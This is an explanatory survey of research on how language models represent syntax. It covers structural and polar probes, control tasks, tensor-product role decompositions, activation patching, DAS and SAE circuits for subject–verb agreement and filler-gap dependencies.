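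| What the probe reads | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 |
| ELMo's starting vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The first row is high because almost half of all links join neighbouring words. A companion probe estimated each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of $Bh_i$, and for BERT large it found the top word in about 90 percent of sentences. Letting $B$ produce more than about 128 numbers per word brought no further improvement, so the tree seems to occupy a small part of the hidden state.

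### Why the squared distance suits a tree

Coenen and colleagues showed that squaring the distance matters, because ordinary distances could not match most trees. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree, "The", "cabinet" and "are", each one link from "keys" and two links from the others. If ordinary distance matched the tree, "keys" would have to lie halfway between "The" and "cabinet", and halfway between "The" and "are". "Cabinet" and "are" would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

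Squared distance avoids the contradiction. Coenen and colleagues proved that it can reproduce any tree exactly by giving every link its own direction at right angles to all the others. Put "are" at zero and let each other word be its head plus one new unit vector:

- "keys" is $e_1$
- "The" is $e_1 + e_2$
- "cabinet" is $e_1 + e_3$
- "to", "the" and "old" are $e_1 + e_3$ plus $e_4$, $e_5$ and $e_6$ respectively.

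The difference between "old" and "are" is $e_1 + e_3 + e_6$. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is 3, which is the number of links between the two words. The same holds for every pair of words, because the path between them always consists of perpendicular unit steps.

Placing each word at a random step from its syntactic head would roughly produce this arrangement, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. This makes the geometry plausible, but it does not show that BERT's layers build it this way.

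BERT's states also depart from the ideal in a way that varies with the type of grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link after the probe's transformation ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 across relation types. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about the type of a link, which the structural probe cannot output.

### Adding the type and direction of a link

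The structural probe can link "keys" to "are", but it cannot tell that "keys" is the subject or that the verb is the head. The polar probe, which Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads both from the direction of the line between the two words. For each link $e$ it computes $p_e = B(h_{\text{dependent}} - h_{\text{head}})$. Besides the structural probe's error, training also minimises

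$$\big( \cos(p_e, p_{e'}) - s_{e,e'} \big)^2$$

over pairs of links, usually from different sentences. The target $s_{e,e'}$ is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 otherwise. All subject links should therefore point the same way, and object links should be at right angles to them. An arrow that points the opposite way has its head and dependent reversed.

The two parts of the training can conflict. In "the old rusty cabinet", both adjectives attach to "cabinet" with the same type of link. If both links had length 1 and pointed the same way, "old" and "rusty" would land on the same point, but they are two links apart in the tree, so the probe has to compromise. Diego-Simón and colleagues still reported in 2024 that it recovered labelled, directed links nearly twice as well as the structural probe, which was not designed to do this.

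### Could a probe learn the grammar itself?

A probe is trained on sentences paired with their trees, so it might learn English grammar from them and use the hidden states mainly to identify the words. Hewitt and Manning's test with an untrained LSTM suggests that some of this happens. The probe scored 11 points higher with that LSTM than simply linking neighbouring words did, although the LSTM had never learned to combine words into sentences. BERT large scored about 23 points higher than the untrained LSTM, and that gap is better evidence about BERT than its total score of 82.5 percent.

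*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a more general check. A control task gives each word form a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. In a control for part of speech, "keys" might always have label 17 and "cabinet" label 4. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. For dependency links, the control randomly assigns each word form a rule, such as attaching to the first or last word of the sentence.

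Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe reaches 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, while a second reaches 96 and 70 percent. Their selectivities are 5 and 26 percentage points, so the second probe is better evidence about the language model, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were much more selective than common probes with a hidden layer. Dropout, a way to restrain a network during training, barely improved the selectivity of the larger probes.

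High selectivity rules out one shortcut, but a probe could still link "drink" to "tea" because their meanings are related, without using the sentence's grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing the content words with invented ones and keeping the grammatical words and endings. The example sentence might become "The glorps to the fennish dorlet are". Using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense versions.

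Both probes did worse on nonsense sentences with every model, one of them by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. They still beat the baselines in most cases, but for BERT one probe's lead shrank by 53 percent. The probes evidently benefit from meaning, but part of the loss could also come from the language models, which were not trained on these words and may analyse the sentences less well than ordinary ones.

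Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raised the more basic objection that hidden states cannot contain more information about the tree than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. A probe's score therefore indicates only how easy the tree is to extract.

### Nearby words and deep links

An average score over ordinary text can also hide which links a probe finds. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT large. They trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from blogs and other web pages, with trees that people had annotated, and tested them on 1,869 more. They also wrote a program that generated about 80,000 test sentences from templates:

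| Template | Example | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | distance without a second noun |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | distance and intervening nouns |
| Centre-embedding | The cat that the fox chases moves | depth, and distance for the outer verb |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | depth at a constant distance |

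In the web sentences, the probes' accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart and as the head lay deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten links, the probes did no better than raw distances between hidden states. Surprisal, which measures how hard a word was for the model to predict, made little difference. In a classifier that predicted the probes' successes from all these properties together, the distance between words and the depth of the head again mattered most.

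The surprisal result seems more favourable to probes than the result from nonsense sentences. The two results are compatible, though, because a surprising word in a blog is still a known word with a meaning.

In the templates, when only adverbs separated subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that learning the types of links makes the polar probe depend less on distance. Greater depth reduced accuracy even when subject and verb were adjacent. Within a centre-embedded sentence, however, the probes were more accurate on the inner subjects than the outer ones, because the inner subjects are closer to their verbs.

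Even one prepositional phrase made the probes produce more incorrect trees than correct ones. The probes often linked the verb to both nouns, as in Diego-Simón and colleagues' example "The keys to the cabinet are big." A spanning tree has no loops, so the probes could not then link the nouns to each other, and the tree for the phrase was also wrong.

The probe made more errors when both nouns had the same number, as in "The keys to the cabinets are", because a second noun that matches the verb could also be its subject. Language models choosing a verb form are instead more likely to make a mistake when the nouns differ in number, since a second noun that matches supports the correct form. The probe also made more errors when the verb was ungrammatical, as in "The keys to the cabinet is".

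BERT large had somewhat less trouble with prepositional phrases, perhaps because an encoder also uses later words. "Two" is one link from "left" in "The two left early" but two links from it in "The two left shoes did not match". A decoder's states for "two" and "left" are the same in both sentences because the words up to that point are the same. Any probe must therefore give both pairs the same distance, so at least one estimate is wrong. The spanning tree for the second sentence can still be correct if "shoes" is close enough to both words.

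Despite these errors, the probes recovered links far more accurately than raw distances or a baseline based only on word positions. The bias towards nearby words may also come from the probes' training data, web sentences in which most links join neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training on sentences with more long and deep links, which would help to show whether the errors come from the probe or the model. Some test sentences are also very unusual, such as one with a grandma who "gently eagerly playfully happily and nervously plays". A model that has rarely seen such strings may not analyse them correctly.

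### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If probes measure grammatical knowledge, models whose hidden states yield more accurate trees should do better on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes for each model on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and the head-word probe. The orthogonal probe rotates the hidden state and then stretches each axis separately. The head-word probe picks each word's head from all the other words, so it also predicts the direction of the link. To reduce the influence of word meanings, they first subtracted each word's starting vector from its hidden state. They used the layer where each probe worked best on the treebank.

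Agarwal and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts the acceptable sentence "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" with the same sentence using "aggravates". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They then fitted a line across the 32 models to predict BLiMP accuracy from the probe's score on the acceptable sentences. The table gives the adjusted $R^2$, roughly the share of the differences in accuracy between models that the probe score explains. It can fall slightly below zero when the predictor is useless.

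| Sentences | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.049 | 0.035 | −0.033 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.033 | −0.027 | −0.028 |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.268 | 0.364 | 0.005 |

In this table, only the structural and orthogonal probes' results for anaphor agreement are statistically significant. Anaphor agreement requires a word like "themselves" to match the noun it refers to. The probes explained almost nothing about subject–verb agreement, where the correct answer depends on a link in the syntax tree.

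Agarwal and colleagues doubt even the anaphor result because of a control probe. They trained it to recover distances between words in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. The probe used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, and this setup removed nearly all the information about context. Yet its score predicted how well the models handled irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299. When researchers test many phenomena, a single correlation of this size is weak evidence that a probe has found the relevant grammar.

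The lack of correlation across 32 models is also limited evidence. A modest relationship would be hard to detect if most models have similar BLiMP scores, and the estimate for all of BLiMP was positive for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared individual sentences within each model. They checked whether the structural probe found the one link that matters in sentences from four difficult sets, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate". After they removed sentences without a suitable link, between 236 and 972 pairs per set remained.

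In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40 to 60 percent of pairs for most models, while two coin tosses would agree 50 percent of the time. A broader test compared the average UUAS of sentences from pairs a model got right and pairs it got wrong. Only eight of the 67 sets had a significantly higher average for the correct pairs in at least five models.

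These results fit the errors that Diego-Simón and colleagues found. A probe biased towards nearby words may link "vase" to "aggravate" even if the model has identified "prints" as the subject. The model might also predict the verb from grammatical number alone, without encoding the rest of the tree in a form a linear probe can read. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues intervened on what probes detect, and the effects on predictions varied between models and probes.

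### Words bound to roles in one hidden state

The structural probe needs a hidden state for every word, but a decoder can also gather information about the whole sentence at one position. The full stop is the first token after the words, so it can attend to all of them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated how a single vector at the full stop can distinguish "The spy helped the poet" from "The poet helped the spy". Adding one vector per word would give the same result for both sentences.

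Their method, DISCOVER, assumes that the state combines each word, the filler, with its position or grammatical function, the role. It approximates the state as

$$h \approx W\Big( \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i \Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to form a table. Suppose that "spy" is (1, 0), "poet" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

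$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by the subject vector returns that table's subject, which is (1, 0), or "spy", for the first table and (0, 1), or "poet", for the second. The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ convert the table into a vector of the model's usual size. The researchers specify the words and the type of role, and training finds the numbers that best match the model's states.

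McCoy and colleagues applied this to seven decoders, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, at five layers each. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the state at its full stop, then gave it the DISCOVER approximation of that state instead. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the network reconstructed the sentence perfectly from both the real and the approximate states.

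*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports a similar fit for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The approximation explained over 90 percent of the variance in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60 percent in three language models. These sentences differ in only three words, so the variance the approximation misses in the language models probably depends on particular combinations of words.

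The fitted $W$ can also replace ordinary probes. The researchers inverted it to extract the vector for the subject, then compared that vector with those for all possible words. This probe was about as accurate as one trained directly to identify the subject, and the same word vectors also worked for objects. This suggests that the model encodes "actor" in much the same way whether it is the subject or the object.

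Neither result shows that the roles are grammatical, because the subject is always the second word in these simple sentences, so the roles "subject" and "second word" fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with more varied sentences that included passives and subordinate clauses. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, fitted these much better than roles based on its place in the dependency tree. These models seem to store mainly word order at the full stop.

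At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network reconstructed 96 percent of the varied sentences perfectly from the positional approximations, but only 71 percent from the real states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the pattern imprecisely and that their equation removes the noise. However, this network is not part of GPT-OSS, so its success does not show that GPT-OSS uses this information.

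One experiment tested directly whether GPT-OSS uses the sentence structure in its hidden states. The model performed six tasks, including turning sentences into the passive, changing their tense and forming questions, while the researchers replaced its hidden states for the input words at all 25 layers with approximations. The best approximation method used roles specific to each task and assumed that every state also contained the preceding words. It kept GPT-OSS's accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

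McCoy and colleagues then changed one part of the structure at a time. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adj}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adj}})$$

GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, it did so in 98 percent of cases when the edit moved an adjective, 89 percent for a prepositional phrase and 96 percent for a relative clause. Across 31 kinds of edit, including arithmetic and computer code, the average was 90 percent. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's own state, but moving it to another role worked much less well without also editing the states of other words.

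These edits could have worked by changing word order alone. In a further test with passives and tense, edits that followed grammatical structure succeeded, while edits that followed only linear order mostly failed. GPT-OSS therefore encodes grammatical structure when it performs these tasks. The full stops came from sentences with no such task, which may be why word order was more prominent there.

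*A Unifying Perspective* describes a related experiment in which language models had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an active one. The experiment compared ordinary activation patching with patches calculated from the fitted word and role vectors. In OLMo-2-13B, the effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and tokens. But patching affects the answer at only a few positions, so agreement at the many others provides little information. These sentences again do not separate grammatical roles from word positions.

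McCoy and colleagues also checked whether DISCOVER had simply memorised a vector for every combination of word and role. They withheld some combinations from its training, such as "scientist" as a subject, and tested it on sentences that contained them. If several combinations are new, a method given only the leftover words and roles would have to match them at random, and with three of each it would be right one time in six. DISCOVER did clearly better than this for the full stops in all seven models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. A memorised list could not produce this result, so the models must combine words and roles in a fairly regular way.

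Several other mathematical schemes for combining words and roles are special cases of the same equation, so a good fit does not identify which one a model uses. It also does not show how the layers produce the encoding. Like any probe, this version of DISCOVER can test only roles that a researcher has proposed. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues introduced a version that learns the roles, but they tested it on small recurrent networks with an artificial language task, not on a large language model processing English.

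## Interventions on grammatical dependencies

A probe can recover the link between the subject "keys" and the verb "are" even if the model doesn't use that link to choose the verb. Interventions such as activation patching test whether the model does use it. The result is clear only if the intervention changes the subject's number and nothing else, and methods differ mainly in how they try to isolate number.

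### Moving one activation

Suppose a researcher uses activation patching on a 12-layer decoder, moving hidden states one at a time from a run on "The key to the old cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the old cabinet". "Keys" and "key" must each be a single token so that the positions match. The outcome is the preference for "are" over "is":

$$m = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})}$$

Each time the ratio doubles, $m$ rises by 1. Suppose the plural version gives "are" a probability of 0.64 and "is" a probability of 0.04, so that $m = 4$, and the singular version gives the reverse, so that $m = -4$. Replacing single states in the plural run might then produce these results:

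| State replaced | P(are) | P(is) | $m$ | Share of the way to the singular run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4 | 0% |
| "keys" after layer 2 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −3 | 88% |
| "cabinet" after layer 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4 | 0% |
| "keys" after layer 10 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4 | 0% |
| "cabinet" after layer 10 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −3 | 88% |

The last column is the change in $m$ divided by 8, the difference in $m$ between the two runs. After layer 2, the choice of verb depends on the state at "keys", and after layer 10 it depends on the state at "cabinet". Attention must have copied the grammatical number from "keys" to "cabinet" between those layers. Patching the heads there one at a time can show which ones copied it.

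Two other results are certain in advance, so only patches at the layers in between are informative. Replacing the starting vector of "keys" reproduces the singular run exactly, because the inputs differ only in that token. Replacing the state at "cabinet" after the last layer also gives the singular run's predictions, because only the output matrix is still to be applied, as in the late patches on ambiguous words.

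### Removing number or swapping it

A whole hidden state holds much more than number, so researchers also try to change a single property. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing (2021) removes the property and checks whether the predictions suffer. It starts with a linear probe for number, whose weights form a vector $w$ of length 1, and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along $w$:

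$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the state after a plural subject is $(3, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 2.6$, and subtracting $2.6w$ gives the new state $(1.44, -1.08)$. Its dot product with $w$ is zero, so this probe can no longer detect number. Other directions might still encode number, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much harm comes from removing directions in general.

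Even an intervention that removes only number information leaves the model in a state that is neither singular nor plural, which may never have occurred in training. The test can also miss information that the model uses. If a model treats every subject as singular unless something marks it as plural, removing number information from a singular sentence may not change the model's predictions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, swaps the property between two sentences instead. In its simplest version it learns one direction $a$, also of length 1, and gives the state from one sentence, $h_b$, the value along $a$ that a second sentence has in its state, $h_s$:

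$$h' = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a$$

Let $a$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$, the plural state $(3, 1)$ and the singular state $(1, -3)$. Their values along $a$ are 2.6 and −1.8, and replacing the plural state's value with the singular state's produces $(0.36, -2.52)$. This new state keeps the plural state's value in the direction at right angles to $a$. Training finds $a$ by repeating the swap on many sentence pairs and adjusting only $a$, not the language model, so that the model gives a higher probability to the verb that fits the second sentence.

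Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the model's predictions, so it won't choose a direction that has no effect on them. But training rewards any direction that changes the verb on the training sentences, even one the model doesn't normally rely on, so a researcher has to test the direction on sentences that differ from the training set.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses no learned probes or directions. Its method changes the hidden state in small steps that raise the model's score for "are" and lower its score for "is". The paper evaluates interventions on completeness (whether the property changes as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stay the same). On two collections of grammatical tests, the method had a better combination of the two than earlier methods. It is less useful for showing what a model encodes, because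 each step at the last layer just adds a multiple of the difference between the output vectors for "are" and "is". This would change the verb even in a model that did not encode the subject's number.

### How Pythia-70M carries number to the verb

In 2021 Finlayson and colleagues used interventions to investigate whether models use common mechanisms for subject–verb agreement in different sentences. More recent work breaks the mechanism down into SAE features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues describe a behaviour as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the effects of one feature on another. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov worked out such circuits for Pythia-70M, a six-layer decoder, using three of Marks and colleagues' sets of sentence pairs and an added set with longer relative clauses.

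They measured the model's preference over 367 verb pairs, such as "goes" and "go". A single pair would have been misleading. "Is" and "are" often introduce another verb, as in "is running", so a feature that affects their probabilities may concern tense rather than number. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the circuit they found would work like this:

1. The starting vector for "keys" already contains features for plural nouns. The first feed-forward step adds more of them, including feature 134. In Pythia this step runs in parallel with attention, so at this point it has access only to the word itself.
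2. On a direct route, attention copies the number from "keys" to "cabinet", the last word. In the final layer, feature 966 then makes plural verbs more likely.
3. On an indirect route, the word right after the subject, "to", receives the number first. In layer 3, one feature there is active after singular subjects and another after plural ones. The singular one suppresses feature 429 at "cabinet" in layer 5, and the plural one activates it. Feature 429 also promotes plural verbs.
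4. A feature of the output matrix favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. This suppression matters more than the features that promote plural verbs.

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured one link in the circuit by setting feature 134 at a plural noun to its value in the matching singular sentence. In sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", this moved feature 966 at the last word an average of 75 percent of the way to its singular value. A single attention head in the final layer accounted for 56 percent of this link.

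The indirect route also helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural "lawyers" interferes, more than the singular "lawyer" does in "The lawyer that the ministers". When the main subject is plural, the model copies feature 429 to every token of the relative clause. This helps with the main verb later on but interferes with the verb inside the clause. Removing the feature at "minister" strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs.

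The circuit does not explain the hard part of agreement, which is how the model picks "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the source of the number. That choice depends on the attention heads' query and key vectors, so Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on these. Ablating a single query feature in the important final-layer head weakened the link by more than half in 11.04 percent of cases. Ablating a random direction did so in 11.62 percent, so the features were no more informative than chance.

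### Effects that mislead

An SAE has thousands of features and patching each one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a feature. The estimate can be wrong when the full change is large. If a later component responds only when a feature is above 1, a tiny increase from 0 has no effect, but setting the feature to 3 does. For sentences like "The man that the dog", Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one of three plural-noun features using gradients, although patching later showed that the other two also had strong effects. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradients missed important features in the starting vectors, so the researchers patched every feature there.

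Changing a feature can also have a strong effect that the feature doesn't have in normal runs. When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised feature 961 in layer 5 at the last word of sentences with a relative clause, the model consistently shifted towards plural verbs. But in normal runs the feature's value depended on whether the noun inside the clause was singular or plural, while the next verb had to agree with the main subject. The intervention had put the model in a state that doesn't occur when it handles this kind of agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also required a feature's normal values to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences.

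Redundancy distorts the results in another way. In the same sentences, eight plural features in Pythia's starting vectors each shifted the model's preference by 20 to 64 percent of the distance to the singular sentence. These shares add up to 360 percent, so the features cannot each account for a separate part of the effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split what should be one feature into several overlapping ones.

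A backup component, which can take over when another fails, causes the opposite error. If either of two components is enough to produce "are", ablating one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may dismiss both. Feature 966, for instance, has a very similar feature in the same layer that is always active along with it. Ablating the two together would give a better estimate of what they contribute.

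In the larger models, the researchers studied only the features of the starting vectors, not the whole circuit. One plural feature dominated in each model. The table shows how far a swap of its value moved the preference towards the other sentence in the pair:

| Model | Sentence type | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Prepositional phrase ("The men in the park") | 0.63 | 0.26 |
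| | Main subject before a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Subject next to its verb, inside the clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Main subject before a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Subject next to its verb, inside the clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Main subject before a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
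| | Subject next to its verb, inside the clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

A value of 1 means the swap moved the preference all the way, and 1.10 means it went slightly too far. In all three models, removing the plural feature had its largest effect when the subject was next to the verb. With more words between them, the preference apparently depends on more than this one feature.

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default, because nearly all the noun features they found were active for plurals. Llama had one feature that was active for singular nouns, and Pythia had several in the longest sentences. The table fits their conclusion for Pythia and Gemma, where removing the plural mark had a larger effect than adding it, but not for Llama, where adding it had the larger effect.

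### What English filler-gap constructions share

Agreement in Pythia-70M uses the same noun features in all the sentence types but different routes to the verb. Filler-gap dependencies raise the question of sharing more sharply, because linguists use one analysis for constructions that look quite different. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven of them:

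| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
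| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

In each pair, the model has to predict what follows the verb, which is an object if there is no gap and something else, often a full stop, if there is one. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction that switches between the two. They did this separately for each layer and each position from the filler to the verb, in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their score is the change in the logarithm of the model's preference, like the drop in $m$ in the patching example.

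The important test was to learn the direction from six constructions and apply it to the seventh. A direction that only meant "no object comes next" could pass this test, so one control compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, such as "liked" and "ran". Another control used subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. At every position in single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the unseen construction than on either control. This is good evidence that the model's representations of these constructions share more than a prediction that a full stop comes next.

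The sharing was partial, however. Directions learned from sentences with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what", even within one construction, although linguists do not usually treat this difference as structural. Boguraev and colleagues also learned directions from single constructions and tested them on the others. Directions from common constructions tended to transfer well, while rare constructions such as the pseudo-cleft benefited most from directions learned elsewhere. They suggest that rare constructions do not occur often enough in training for a model to develop separate mechanisms for them. Relative clauses are an exception, since they are the most common of the seven constructions but transfer poorly to the others. In such a small sample, one or two exceptions considerably weaken the evidence for a pattern.

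Transfer was also weak between sentences of different depth. In sentences like "I know who the man said that the boy liked", a direction learned from sentences with one clause worked as far as "man", failed around "said", and partly recovered by "liked". The early success is expected, because at "man" a decoder has no information that a second clause will follow. The failure at "said" is harder to interpret. The model may have a separate mechanism for longer sentences, or the direction may have failed because the sentences used to learn it had no clause-introducing verb like "say" at that position.

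### Three attention heads and a test on new words

DAS on the residual stream can't show which components put the information there. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched individual attention heads and feed-forward steps in Pythia and Gemma 3 models, using the same seven constructions with a larger vocabulary. In Pythia 1B, patching heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 (counting from zero) had a notably large effect in all seven constructions. The early layers process the filler, these heads pass information about it to the verb, and later feed-forward steps turn that information into a prediction. A control on capital cities, with sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", showed a different pattern.

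Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts. "No student has liked any" can continue as a normal sentence, but "The student has liked any" can't. They tested eight such contexts, including conditionals, questions and superlatives, and found no common pattern. After "no", for example, the information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine grammar with the meaning of the word that allows "any" or "ever", and that this combination varies by context. The finding makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because it shows that patching does not give the same result for every phenomenon.

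Two constructions can rely on the same head and still send different information through it, so the researchers also tested whether the heads improve the model's grammar. They multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs. Accuracy on most filler-gap tests rose with the factor, unless it was already near its maximum. It also rose for types of gap that had not been used to choose the heads, such as missing subjects.

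Agreement improved too, but only in sentences with an attractor between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may handle hierarchical structure in general. This can be reconciled with the DAS result, where directions for filler-gap sentences had little effect on agreement, if the heads copy fillers and subject number along different directions of the same output. The model would then use the same heads to move information in both phenomena but represent the information itself separately.

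The studies disagree more directly on how far DAS can be trusted. Kumon and Yanaka trained it on 200 sentence pairs per construction and tested it on two sets, one with the training vocabulary and one with new words in a new template. The learned directions largely stopped working on the second set, while ordinary patching gave nearly the same results on both. They conclude that DAS had learned features of the training sentences instead of the dependency. They also point out that some of the words to be predicted in Boguraev and colleagues' tests had occurred in training. Shared words may therefore explain some of the transfer between constructions.

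This comparison unfairly favors ordinary patching, though, because patching requires no training and moves everything a component holds, including any information specific to the new words. A single learned direction has to work for all of them. The failure shows that these directions were too narrow, but a broader training set might have produced better ones. When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to single heads instead of the residual stream, its results were closer to those of patching.

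All these sentences come from templates, which keeps the pairs closely matched but makes the sentences much more uniform than normal text. Kumon and Yanaka therefore also tried 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, and the same three heads had high scores. In a practical test, they amplified the corresponding heads in Gemma 3 1B and measured accuracy on HANS, a set of inference problems where superficial reading often leads to wrong answers. Accuracy rose only from 52.3 to 54.9 percent, and guessing gives about 50 percent.

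### Where a gap is not allowed

Some parts of a sentence cannot contain a gap, and linguists call them islands. English speakers accept "What did she say that he bought?" but not "What did she meet the man who bought?", because the relative clause "who bought" is an island. A model that only stored the filler ("what") and matched it to a later verb with a missing object would accept both.

Boguraev and Mahowald extended DAS to islands in *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and treated the blocking of the dependency as a matter of degree. Comparing a direction's effect at the verb inside an island with its effect in an ordinary question can show whether information about the filler still influences the prediction there.

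When Kumon and Yanaka amplified their three heads, accuracy on BLiMP's island tests improved noticeably. If the heads only passed on the filler, amplifying them might make a gap more likely in forbidden positions as well as permitted ones. The improvement fits Kumon and Yanaka's view that the heads handle hierarchical structure more generally. But accuracy also rose on tests of quantifiers and of words like "any", so the improvement was not specific to islands.

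### From one language to another

A direction that represents plural subjects in general might also work in another language. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions with DAS in one language and applied them in others. For instance, a direction learned from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" should change the Italian verb from "è" to "sono" after "L'uomo vicino alla tavola".

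The researchers tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and missing objects in embedded questions (filler-gap sentences). The study covers 15 languages but includes filler-gap sentences for only seven. In one control, the model had to choose between unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". In another, they applied each direction to a different grammatical phenomenon. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in both controls, for all three phenomena and all four models.

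It was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance, measured with a database of syntactic properties, lowered the score by 0.43 to 0.58 for number, 0.32 to 0.50 for gender, and 0.54 to 1.04 for filler-gap sentences, depending on the position. Belonging to the same language family was a less consistent predictor. Grammar may not be the only cause, because similar languages also tend to share tokens and related words, and the study could not separate these influences.

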